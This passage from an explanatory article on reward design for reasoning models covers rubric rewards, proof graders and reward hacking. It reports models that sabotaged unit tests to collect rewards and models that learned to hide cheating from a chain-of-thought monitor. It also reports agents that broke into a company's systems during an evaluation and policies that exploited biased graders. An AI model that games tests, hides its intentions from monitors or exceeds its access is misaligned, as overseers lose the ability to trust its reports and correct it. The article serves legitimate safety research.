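If the student writes "She sold 24 gallons", the student might have given "24" a probability of 0.40 where the teacher gives it 0.02. The reward for that token is then ln(0.02/0.40), or about −3.0. The penalty falls on the token where the solution goes wrong, and computing the teacher's probabilities takes only one pass over the text. Over many solutions, maximising this reward moves the student's output distribution towards the teacher's.

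DeepSeek-AI had instead trained its smaller models to imitate solutions written by R1. A student that only imitates gets no feedback on its own mistakes, which seldom appear in the teacher's solutions. On-policy distillation gives the student feedback on the text it produces.

The distillation reward has the same form as PRIME's log-ratio, with a teacher replacing the reward model and the student replacing the frozen copy. PRIME's reward model has to learn from answer checks during training, while a teacher can give useful feedback from the first solution. Whether distillation costs less than outcome-only training depends on whether the developer already has a teacher or must pay to train one.

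A policy that only imitates a teacher is also limited by that teacher. Setlur and colleagues point out that rewarding a policy only for a prover's progress resembles imitating the prover, so they keep the outcome reward to let the policy surpass the prover. For the same reason, distillation alone can't explain where the strongest teacher comes from.

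## Correct answers reached by bad reasoning or cheating, 2025 to 2026

Almost every comparison so far has counted correct answers, but a model can reach a correct answer through bad reasoning or cheating. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues found errors in models' reasoning traces on grade-school arithmetic. In 2025, researchers found such errors much more common in competition mathematics, and OpenAI found one of its own models passing software tests without writing the software.

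### Unsound solutions to competition problems

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, by rewarding correct final answers. The trained model wrote four solutions to each of 170 problems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of the ways bad reasoning had led to correct answers. Four annotators with training in advanced mathematics then checked the solutions by hand and revised the list.

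The researchers call a correct answer with unsound reasoning a false positive, because it passes the answer check. The term covers errors in the reasoning trace and gaps, where no step is false but the argument is missing a necessary part.

| Type of false positive | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | Dividing by x without ruling out x = 0 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
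| Overgeneralisation | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then claiming the rule for every n | 21 |
| Miracle step | Jumping from confused working to the right result | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, which turns out to be the case that matters | 18 |
| Irrelevant error | Getting x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for \|x\| | 15 |

The annotators rejected the reasoning behind 152 of this model's 403 right answers, or 38%. The rate was much higher on harder problems. For this model and a second one from the same study combined, they rejected the reasoning behind 14% of right answers on MATH, 41% on AIME 2024 and 53% on OlympiadBench. Uesato and colleagues' argument that a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer seems much weaker for olympiad problems than for school arithmetic.

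The standard was strict, though. AIME requires only a numerical answer, so contestants lose no marks for relying on a pattern they haven't proved. Of the 131 cases in the table, 55 involve neglected preconditions or overgeneralisation, which a teacher might call a lack of rigour.

In a miracle step, a model states a correct answer without deriving it. For example, one model had to find every pair of functions that satisfies an equation. After two failed guesses, it wrote down the correct pair, checked it for n = 1, and declared it the only solution.

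To find out where such answers come from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any working and collected its 64 most probable answers. These included the right answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. On AIME, which has 1,000 possible answers, 64 random guesses would include the right one about 6% of the time. The right answer was among the model's 64 for 83% of problems where it had produced a miracle step, compared with 63% for other false positives. The researchers think the model had probably memorised many of these answers in pre-training, but acknowledge that the evidence is correlational.

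The paper's examples look at least as much like informed estimation as memory. One AIME question asks how many whole numbers up to 2024 have a certain property, and the answer is 809. The model's candidates included 506, 1012 and 1518, which are a quarter, a half and three-quarters of 2024, and the right answer is very close to two-fifths of it. Whether the model estimates or remembers, it can reach the answer without deriving it, and an answer check rewards it for doing so.

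Stronger models made the same kinds of mistake. The researchers picked 32 problems that their small model had sometimes answered correctly but never by sound reasoning, and gave each to four leading models of 2025. Annotators rejected the reasoning behind 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These rates are probably well above those for ordinary problems, because the researchers chose problems where shortcuts were likely. The o4-mini rate may also be too high, because that model often left out steps the annotators needed to see.

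### Grading the working against a rubric

Mang and colleagues then replaced the answer check with a rubric reward. Gemini wrote a ten-point marking scheme for each training problem, meant to suit any valid method. A scheme might give points for checking that a quantity isn't zero, or for showing how one result leads to the next. Gemini scored sample solutions against these schemes, and they trained a second 4-billion-parameter model to reproduce the scores. The reward was that model's score for the whole solution. The other training settings stayed the same, with about 9,000 problems and 200 training steps.

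The rubric model detected false positives better than the PRM it was compared with, with an F1 score of 0.69 against 0.38. It was still far from reliable, since 17.6% of the solutions it gave full marks were false positives.

The main result is on AIME 2024, where verified pass@1024 rose from 26.7% with the answer reward to 62.6% with the rubric reward. This metric is the share of problems for which at least one of 1,024 attempts had both a right answer and reasoning that Gemini accepted. The gap between ordinary and verified pass@1024 narrowed from 31.2 to 21.3 points, which implies that the ordinary score also rose, from about 58% to 84%. Most of the improvement in the verified score therefore came from reaching right answers on more problems.

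This is a large gain from judging the reasoning, but the rubric model had learned from Gemini, a much stronger model than the one being trained. The answer reward included none of Gemini's knowledge of how to solve the problems. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the benefit of rubrics from the benefit of a strong teacher.

Gemini also judged the solutions in the final test. Human annotators checked 859 of its verdicts and found that it rejected 97% of the solutions they considered unsound, but also 17% of those they accepted. An unsound solution is more likely to get through when a model has 1,024 attempts at a problem. If 100 of those attempts reach the right answer by bad reasoning, and Gemini passes 3% of such solutions at random, there is a 95% chance that it passes at least one.

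The human labels show a much smaller change:

| Reward in training | Right answers | Sound reasoning | Unsound reasoning | Unsound share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 403 | 251 | 152 | 38% |
| Rubric | 457 | 304 | 153 | 33% |

The model trained on rubrics produced 21% more sound solutions and almost exactly the same number of unsound ones. The difference between the two shares could be due to chance.

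The paper also reports that miracle steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50. That count is based on Gemini's labels and excludes every solution that Gemini had given full marks. The researchers excluded these because a rubric reward can't correct an error that the rubric misses. But without them, the count doesn't measure how often the trained model makes such errors.

The two sets of figures can both be right if the errors became less serious. Gemini found fewer miracle steps and neglected preconditions after rubric training, but irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118. One problem gives the position of a point after six rounds of a three-part transformation and asks where it started. The model trained on answers counted each part as a whole round, so it undid only two rounds instead of six. Its answer was still right because the point returns to its starting place every two rounds. The model trained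 on rubrics identified this repetition and solved the problem correctly, but made a slip in an optional check at the end. Both solutions count as false positives, but only the first is based on a misreading of the problem.

### Whether rewarding answers improves reasoning

Outcome training may not be the cause of a high rate of false positives after it, since the base model might have reasoned even worse. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the base model's reasoning with the trained model's, as part of the dispute over whether RLVR teaches models anything new.

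They replaced pass@k with a measure called CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. If D of a model's G solutions to a problem meet both conditions, then

$$\text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1 - \frac{\binom{G-D}{K}}{\binom{G}{K}}$$

Ordinary pass@k uses the same formula with the number of right answers in place of D. Suppose a model writes 100 solutions, of which ten have the right answer and one of those ten also has sound reasoning. Its pass@10 is 67%, and its CoT-Pass@10 is 10%.

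The researchers compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which other researchers had trained from it using answer checks. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as the number of attempts grew, as Yue and colleagues had reported. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The 2025 exam is the better test because it took place after the base model's training data ends. The effect was smaller on two easier benchmarks, and there was none on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

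Wen and colleagues also give a theorem to explain why rewarding answers should favour sound reasoning. Let p be the share of solutions with sound reasoning, α the chance that a sound solution reaches the right answer, and β the same chance for an unsound one. If α is greater than β, and the group of solutions is large, the average GRPO advantages are

$$\text{sound: } \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{unsound: } -\frac{p\,(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

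where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With p = 0.3, α = 0.9 and β = 0.2, sound solutions get +1.00 on average and unsound ones −0.43. Training should therefore make sound reasoning more common.

These averages don't show what happens to false positives, which are unsound solutions that reach the right answer. In this example, a false positive gets +1.20, the same as a sound solution with the right answer. Right answers make up 41% of all solutions here, and 66% of those are sound. If training only made every solution with a right answer more frequent by the same factor, the model would end up always right. Its solutions would be sound 66% of the time, up from 30% at the start, but the other 34% would still be false positives.

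In practice, training does somewhat better than this, probably because a bad method that succeeds on one problem tends to fail on others. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, the share of right answers reached by sound reasoning rose from the first steps, but slowly. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of its solutions still contained flawed reasoning. By then, the model was learning almost nothing from those questions under GRPO, because nearly all its answers to them were right.

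These measurements depend on the judgments of another language model, an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1's successor. It checked each chain of thought several times, and the researchers combined its verdicts in three ways, ranging from accepting a solution if any check passed it to requiring every check to pass it. They also reviewed some verdicts on the hardest problems by hand. Repeated checks reduce random mistakes, but they can't remove a bias that every check shares. Because the judge was distilled from a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning, it might rate long, explicit reasoning like DAPO-Qwen's more highly than a base model's terse solutions. Mang and colleagues' human labels can't be used to check this, because they cover no base model.

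So training on answers probably improves reasoning in mathematics, but it leaves many false positives. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem's assumption can fail. If an unsound method succeeds more reliably than honest work, β is larger than α, the signs of both advantages reverse, and training should make reasoning worse. Such methods are rare in competition mathematics but common in tasks graded by software tests.

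### Passing tests without solving the task

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) describes how OpenAI trained a new reasoning model, then its most advanced, on programming tasks. The model had to add a feature to a codebase and earned a reward if all the unit tests passed.

The model found two ways to cheat that worked on nearly every task. One exploited a bug that let the program exit before all the tests had run, and the other made the testing software skip tests. Reinforcement learning quickly made both common during the training run, until the researchers noticed and fixed the environment. On particular tasks, the model also wrote empty placeholder functions where the tests were thin, read the expected values from the test files, and recovered a reference solution from compiled files that someone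 had forgotten to delete.

The model often wrote down what it was doing. In one case it wrote in its chain of thought that the tests checked only a certain function and that a real solution would be hard, then considered making that function always return "true". OpenAI therefore had an older and weaker model, GPT-4o, read the transcripts and flag cheating. GPT-4o caught 95% of the uses of the two widespread tricks when it could read the chain of thought, and 60% when it could see only the model's actions and final output.

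Process supervision was meant to reward good reasoning steps, whereas the monitor used the reasoning as evidence. That evidence was good partly because nobody had trained the model to make its reasoning look acceptable. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues more generally that a chain of thought may reveal things that training discourages in a model's output, such as an intention to misbehave.

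### What happened when intentions affected the reward

Baker and colleagues tried penalising a less advanced model during training when a monitor recognised bad intentions. To measure cheating independently of the monitor, they made it possible for the model to edit the tests but told it not to. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed all the tests with the model's edits but failed at least one after they restored the originals.

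When the model was rewarded only for passing tests, it learned to cheat more and more, and its chain of thought described the cheating. Halfway through training, a monitor that read only the chain of thought caught nearly all of the cheating. In a second run, the model received the reward only if it both passed the tests and avoided being flagged by the monitor for its chain of thought.

At first, the model trained with the penalty wrote more genuine solutions than the model trained without it, and cheated no more. With further training, it continued to write more genuine solutions and cheated less overall, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor's detection rate fell almost to zero. In one typical transcript, the model discussed reasonable ways to fix the code and which files to look at, then changed a test so that it would pass trivially.

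A simplified version of the two rewards shows why. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds 30% of the time, cheating always succeeds, and the monitor flags every stated plan to cheat and nothing else.

| What the model does | Average reward, tests only | Average reward, tests and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Makes an honest attempt | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Cheats and states the plan | 1 | 0 |
| Cheats without stating the plan | 1 | 1 |

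Early in training, the model states its plan nearly every time it cheats, so the monitor's penalty removes most of the reward for cheating and honest attempts become more common. But the model occasionally cheats without saying so. Those attempts pass the tests without triggering the penalty, so they earn the full reward and reinforcement learning makes them more frequent.

Baker and colleagues also tried leaving the monitor out of training and using it only to reject flagged solutions afterwards, with up to 32 attempts per task. Early on, the model trained with the penalty did better. From about a quarter of the way through training, it increasingly got cheating solutions past the monitor, while the model trained without the penalty rarely did. But by midway through training, the model trained without the penalty often produced 32 flagged solutions in a row and so had nothing to submit.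 Baker and colleagues call this kind of loss a monitorability tax, meaning the performance a developer gives up to keep a model's reasoning informative.

This experiment is evidence against rewarding a model for reasoning that looks well-intentioned while also rewarding it for results it can get by cheating. Baker and colleagues classify their penalty as a form of process-based supervision and conclude that the traditional safety case for such supervision is more complicated than it seemed. They recommend keeping some outcome-based training so that a model can reason freely.

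It is weaker evidence against a stricter process-based objective, in which an overseer judges each action and later success adds no reward. A model would then be rewarded for editing a test only if the overseer approved of the edit. The monitor in this experiment couldn't see the edits, and a monitor that saw them would have caught cheating this simple. More elaborate cheating might be hard to recognise from actions alone, but a model might also struggle to carry it out without reasoning about it in writing.

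A grader can check whether mathematical steps are valid without knowing what the model intended. But if a model can recall or estimate an answer, rewarding valid steps could teach it to write a sound derivation of an answer it already had. The derivation would be useful to a reader but wouldn't show how the model found the answer. Mang and colleagues' rubric experiment doesn't distinguish this effect from a real improvement in reasoning.

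Less direct pressure on the text may have a similar effect. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK's AI Security Institute, told openly available models about weaknesses in a coding environment and asked the models not to exploit them, but the models learned to do so during reinforcement learning. Their stated reasoning stopped matching their behaviour in a run with a KL penalty, but continued to match in a run without one. A plausible reason is that the starting model rarely writes about cheating, so the KL penalty, which discourages moving away from that model, also discourages such statements. Two runs are too few to be confident of this.

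Ordinary outcome training seems to do much less damage. OpenAI reported in *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* that reinforcement learning at the scale of its current models didn't appear to make their reasoning meaningfully less informative, and that models that think longer tend to be easier to monitor.

### Graders that saw the reasoning by accident

Keeping the chain of thought out of the reward turned out to be difficult. Many rewards now come from language models that read and score a transcript, and a small software bug can expose the reasoning to them. If a grader then scores an answer lower because the reasoning shows a bad intention, the effect is the same as that of Baker and colleagues' penalty, even if nobody told the grader to judge intentions.

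Anthropic accidentally let graders see its models' reasoning during reinforcement learning more than once. This affected 8% of the episodes for three of its 2026 models, Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised the company's procedures in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, and praised OpenAI for apparently having avoided the problem.

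OpenAI then built a system to detect such mistakes and found them in its own past training too. It published a study of the consequences, and Redwood reviewed the study in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. The affected grader had scored 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

OpenAI concluded that substantial harm was unlikely, mainly because seeing the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores, and the models' scores on a test of monitorability stayed fairly constant through the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training for another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on monitorability, but it didn't do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

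Redwood Research mostly agreed. Its reviewer wrote that this evidence removed about 80% of the concern he would otherwise have had about deploying the models. The remaining concern is that an effect could be too rare for these measurements to detect. If a model mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marked down only those, the penalty would apply to about one in 67,000 of all training attempts. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error.) The average scores would hardly move, but the model might learn to stop mentioning the goal. The reviewer put the chance that training had suppressed such statements at perhaps 3%.

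Even a tiny share of a very large training run might be enough to damage monitorability. The reviewer guessed that the run might have involved ten trillion tokens, and thought that the affected part could still be larger than most published experiments on how quickly such training damages monitorability. OpenAI ran several experiments on this and found no substantial changes. In all but one of them, the grading affected more samples than in any released model. But OpenAI measured properties such as how confident the reasoning sounded, and rare admissions of bad goals might respond to training at a different speed.

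In such a case the reasoning might still reveal a harmful action while the model was planning it, but researchers would miss earlier evidence that something was wrong with the model's goals. Redwood's reviewer also warned against concentrating only on graders. Later models learn partly from text that earlier ones wrote, and training on outputs can change the reasoning too. Either effect might matter more than a small amount of accidental grading.

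### OpenAI's rules after the summer of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) traced part of the incident to how the evaluation was scored. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, the agents found a general way to cheat within four hours and then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept the results.

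OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning on 29 September. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they advise developers to clean up training tasks so that exploits don't earn rewards, tune graders to penalise attempts to exploit the environment, and hide a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders. Separate monitors still check for harmful actions. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published in November, adds that the company evaluates monitorability both during training and before deployment. For example, it says that a model that states its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves the intention out.

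Taken literally, the rule about graders excludes any PRM that scores the hidden chain of thought, even one that checks only whether the mathematics is valid. It still allows step rewards for an agent's actions and for reasoning that a model writes out in its answer.

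## Training on tasks without an answer key, 2025 to 2026

A program can compare a number with an answer key, but it can't check a poem, a diagnosis or a proof written in ordinary prose. *DeepSeek-R1* gives an early measure of how much this matters. R1-Zero, which DeepSeek-AI had trained only on checkable tasks, did badly on two benchmarks of open-ended requests, AlpacaEval 2.0 and ArenaHard. In both, GPT-4 Turbo compares pairs of responses and picks the better one.

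| Model or stage | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 24.7 | 53.6 |
| R1 after fine-tuning on a small set of readable solutions | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| R1 after the first round of reinforcement learning | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| R1 after fine-tuning on a broader set | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| R1, final version | 87.6 | 92.3 |

More reinforcement learning on checked answers helped little overall, raising one score by 5.7 points and lowering the other by 3.8. Most of the improvement came from the first round of imitation and the last round of reinforcement learning, which added learned rewards for helpfulness and safety.

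R1-Zero's low scores may slightly understate its ability. To limit GPT-4 Turbo's bias towards long responses, DeepSeek-AI showed it only the text after the reasoning, where R1-Zero tended to give only a final answer.

To train the helpfulness reward model, DeepSeek-AI had DeepSeek-V3 compare pairs of responses, judging each pair four times with the responses in random order. It kept 66,000 pairs in which one response was clearly better, and made sure that the preferred responses weren't longer overall. The comparisons used ArenaHard's prompt format, so R1's score on that benchmark partly reflects training against a similar judge. Human votes give some independent support. In January 2025, R1 tied for first place with o1 and a Gemini model, after an adjustment for style, on Chatbot Arena, where people compare responses from anonymous models.

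DeepSeek-AI used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the round's 1,700 steps, because when it used them for longer, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the policy got worse at Codeforces problems. It concluded that scaling up reinforcement learning remained an open problem for tasks such as writing, where a reliable reward is hard to build.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

A preference model has to decide which response is better overall. A rubric divides that judgement into narrower questions, which a language model can answer one at a time. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter policy this way on medical and science questions. They worked at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. Their method has four steps:

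1. A strong language model reads a question and a reference answer, then writes 7 to 20 criteria for a good response. It labels each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.
2. The policy writes 16 responses to the question.
3. A grader, GPT-4o-mini, decides whether each response meets each criterion.
4. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets, and GRPO updates the policy.

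If criterion j has weight w_j, and c_j is 1 when the response meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

An answer check is the special case with a single criterion.

In one of the medical questions, a 65-kilogram man has severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The model must say how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer is to start with about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. Suppose response A calculates 780 mEq and recommends giving all of it. Response B recommends 150 and explains why, but shows no calculation. The criteria below paraphrase the question's rubric and use the weights from the main experiments.

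| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Shows the calculation, then notes the lower dose | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Says that the acidosis is severe and needs caution | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
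| Avoids giving the full amount without a warning | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| **Reward** | | 1.7/5.3 = 0.32 | 3.6/5.3 = 0.68 |

Response B receives about twice as much reward as response A, as it should, but dangerous advice still receives about a third of the full reward. If all 16 responses recommended the full dose, GRPO would reinforce whichever met the most other criteria.

Gunjal and colleagues also had the grader read the whole rubric and give one rating from 1 to 10, which worked better overall than adding up fixed weights. In one experiment, they trained policies on 3,500 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, and tested them on 1,000 others.

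| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Rating from 1 to 10, no guidance | 23.9% |
| Rating with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rating with a model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rating with a physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Rating with a model's rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Much of the gain came from giving the grader better information. Showing it a reference answer added 7.8 points, and turning that answer into a rubric added another 4.2. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method significantly beat ratings made with a reference answer, but the difference is 0.3 points. A rubric written without a reference answer did as well as a rating made with one, which is a more useful finding because many open-ended tasks have no reference answer.

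HealthBench scores responses against rubrics, which is also how these policies were trained. GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions with an answer key, is a more independent check. The best rubric method beat unguided ratings by about 7% in relative terms on GPQA-Diamond, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites a result in which training with answer checks on closed questions and rubrics on open ones beat either reward alone.

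The pitfall criteria didn't improve the policy's score, which was 37.2% with or without them. Gunjal and colleagues suggested that a model writing a rubric can't easily predict which mistakes a policy will make.

### Gaming the grader

Several of the same researchers later examined how much of the rise in a rubric score reflects real improvement. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had also used, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models from different companies then graded the same responses against the same rubrics.

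Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the grader had just begun to credit and measured what share of them the whole panel rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't grow. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak grader on medical questions about as much as the 7-billion-parameter policy did.

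The weak grader's false credits were split about evenly among three kinds of mistake: accepting a response that met only part of a criterion, assuming a claim the response never made, and accepting something related to the topic but different from what the criterion required. The strong grader made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, but only about a seventh as many. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, although its training reward was still rising.

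A developer can detect that peak without paying for a panel. Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then compared the probabilities it assigned to the same text with and without the rubric. The two probabilities get closer as the policy learns to follow the rubric without being shown it. In all four main runs, the gap between them was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. However, the gap measures how well a policy has learned a rubric, so it can't show whether the rubric is bad.

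Bad rubrics were the more serious problem. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical questions using the strong grader, then compared it with the original model. Three judges preferred the trained model's responses on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered conciseness by 2.91, relevance by 1.10, factual correctness by 0.85 and overall quality by 1.02.

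The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Less than 9% depended on checking whether claims were true or whether the response had avoided including what it shouldn't. Listing what a good answer contains is much easier than listing every way an answer can be misleading or bloated. The trained policies wrote longer responses with more claims, and more of those claims were false.

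With the strong grader, the HealthBench score was still rising at the end of training, even though judges without rubrics preferred the untrained model. About three-quarters of HealthBench's weight also goes to criteria that reward an answer for including something. Some of the improvement that Gunjal and colleagues measured may therefore reflect fuller answers rather than better ones.

The evidence is limited because no doctors compared the responses, each setting had only one training run, and the researchers didn't test whether rebalancing the rubrics would solve the problem. But model judges usually favour long answers, so that bias can't explain why the judges preferred the untrained model's shorter ones.

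Uesato and colleagues had recommended outcome feedback for tasks with a reliable and complete metric. In these experiments, a weak grader made the metric unreliable and a one-sided rubric made it incomplete. Better graders made the metric more reliable, but much of the incompleteness remained.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted biases in a grader so that they would know exactly what there was to exploit. They added 0.5 to the reward whenever a response had a chosen feature: certain words, a rigid format, a blessing, or self-praise. That is a large bonus, since they counted any score above 0.5 as success. They tried all four biases on medical and instruction-following tasks, and the policy learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 42.8 on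 HealthBench before training, 47.4 after training with an unaltered grader, and 36.1 after training with a grader that rewarded self-praise.

The policies began exploiting some biases much sooner than others. On instruction-following tasks, they began exploiting the favoured words at about step 116 and self-praise at about step 478. Wang and colleagues link this to how often good responses already had the feature. Early in training, good responses were slightly more likely than bad ones to contain the favoured words, so learning to do the task well also spread the words. Self-praise was more common in bad responses. A bias that favours something good responses already tend to have is probably also the hardest for developers to notice.

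*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes a defence that takes little extra compute. At each training step, it removes a random part of the rubric from the reward so that the policy can't tailor its responses to a fixed list. Removing 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best. As scored by a stronger judge, this improved results by up to 3% on a hard version of HealthBench and 7% on ResearchQA, a set of research questions. However, this method doesn't add criteria that the rubric lacks. *RubricArmor* (2026) points out that defences applied during training leave the rubric's defects in place, and tries to repair those defects before training starts.

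Other researchers revise the rubric as the policy changes. *DR Tulu* (2025), cited by Mahmoud and colleagues, trained a model to carry out research and updated the rubrics during training, because a rubric written in advance can miss faults that appear only later. Mahmoud and colleagues also cite a concern, from a project that used rubrics to train AI research assistants, that a stronger evaluator may not confirm gains measured by a model's own grading.

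### Training a grader for proofs

A proof is objectively right or wrong, like the answer to a maths problem, but it has no final number for a program to compare. Lean can check a proof exactly, but only if it is written in a formal language. DeepSeek-AI had left proofs out of R1's training. Ten months after R1's release, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a DeepSeek model to write proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, using rewards from a learned grader (*DeepSeekMath-V2*).

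Some researchers argue that rewarding final answers brought models close to perfect scores on contests such as AIME without teaching them to prove things. Models trained this way still often wrote invalid proofs, and when judging proofs they often approved ones with obvious flaws.

To build a better judge, the researchers collected 17,503 contest problems that ask for proofs and had an existing model write and revise attempts. Mathematicians scored a sample of these. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fatally flawed one got 0. The grader reads a problem and a proof, with no reference solution, then describes any faults it finds and gives a score. If its score is s′ and the mathematician's is s, its reward is

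$$1 - |s' - s|$$

provided that it follows the required format.

A grader can still earn this reward when it gives a bad proof the right score for invented reasons. Similarly, one of the TIPS checkers improved its verdicts while its step labels got worse.

Shao and colleagues closed the loophole by training a second model, the meta-verifier, to check the grader. Mathematicians rated the grader's written analyses on whether the faults were real and justified the score, and the meta-verifier learned to predict those ratings. The researchers then multiplied the grader's reward by the meta-verifier's rating m:

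$$(1 - |s' - s|) \times m$$

A grader that correctly scores a proof 0 but cites only faults that don't exist now receives no reward. The average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores remained as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier that supplied those ratings had also been part of the reward, so ratings from mathematicians would have been stronger evidence.

The researchers next used the grader to train a model that writes proofs. A model asked to check its own proof tended to declare it correct even when the grader easily found flaws, so they had the model follow each proof with an assessment of it and rewarded both. The grader's score for the proof has a weight of 0.76 in the reward. The score for the assessment has a weight of 0.24 and depends on how accurately the assessment predicts the grader's score and describes the proof's faults.

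| Grader's score for the proof | Model's own score | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | up to 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | up to 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | up to 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | up to 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

When the grader detects a fault, the model always earns a higher reward for admitting it than for hiding it. Fixing the fault earns an even higher reward, which gives the model an incentive to look for errors before it finishes.

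As the model improved, its mistakes became subtler and harder to label. The researchers had the grader analyse each new proof many times, and used votes from the meta-verifier to decide whether the reported faults were real. This works because confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one. If enough analyses with the lowest score passed the meta-verifier's check, that score became the label. If no reported fault was confirmed, the label was 1. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to mathematicians. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling completely, and in spot checks its labels agreed well with expert judgement.

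### How good the proofs were

For the hardest problems, the trained model wrote 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times. It then used the criticisms to revise the best proofs, stopping when one passed all 64 analyses or after 16 rounds. Mathematicians marked the results.

| Contest | Result |
|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another |
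| Putnam 2024, for North American undergraduates | 118 of 120 points (best human score: 90) |

The olympiad scores were high enough for gold medals. People judged these proofs, so the scores are much better evidence than a rising score from the grader that trained the model. They show that reinforcement learning with a learned grader can produce very strong reasoning on problems without a final answer to check.

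The contest results don't show how much of the success came from the reward, because they also depended on a compute-heavy search, and Shao and colleagues didn't report the same search with a model trained only on final answers. With a single attempt at each of 91 easier problems, their model scored higher than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the scores came from the same grader that had supplied its training reward. The Chinese and Putnam problems had also been public since 2024, so some solutions may have been in the training data.

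Passing 64 analyses is strong evidence only against faults the model can detect. If each analysis has an independent 10% chance of detecting a fault, all 64 will miss it about 0.1% of the time. But because the analyses come from one model, a fault it can't detect will pass every time.

Seed-Prover, a system that writes formal proofs that can be checked exactly, also solved five of the six problems at the 2025 olympiad. With a learned grader, a model can instead write proofs in ordinary language, which many more people can read.

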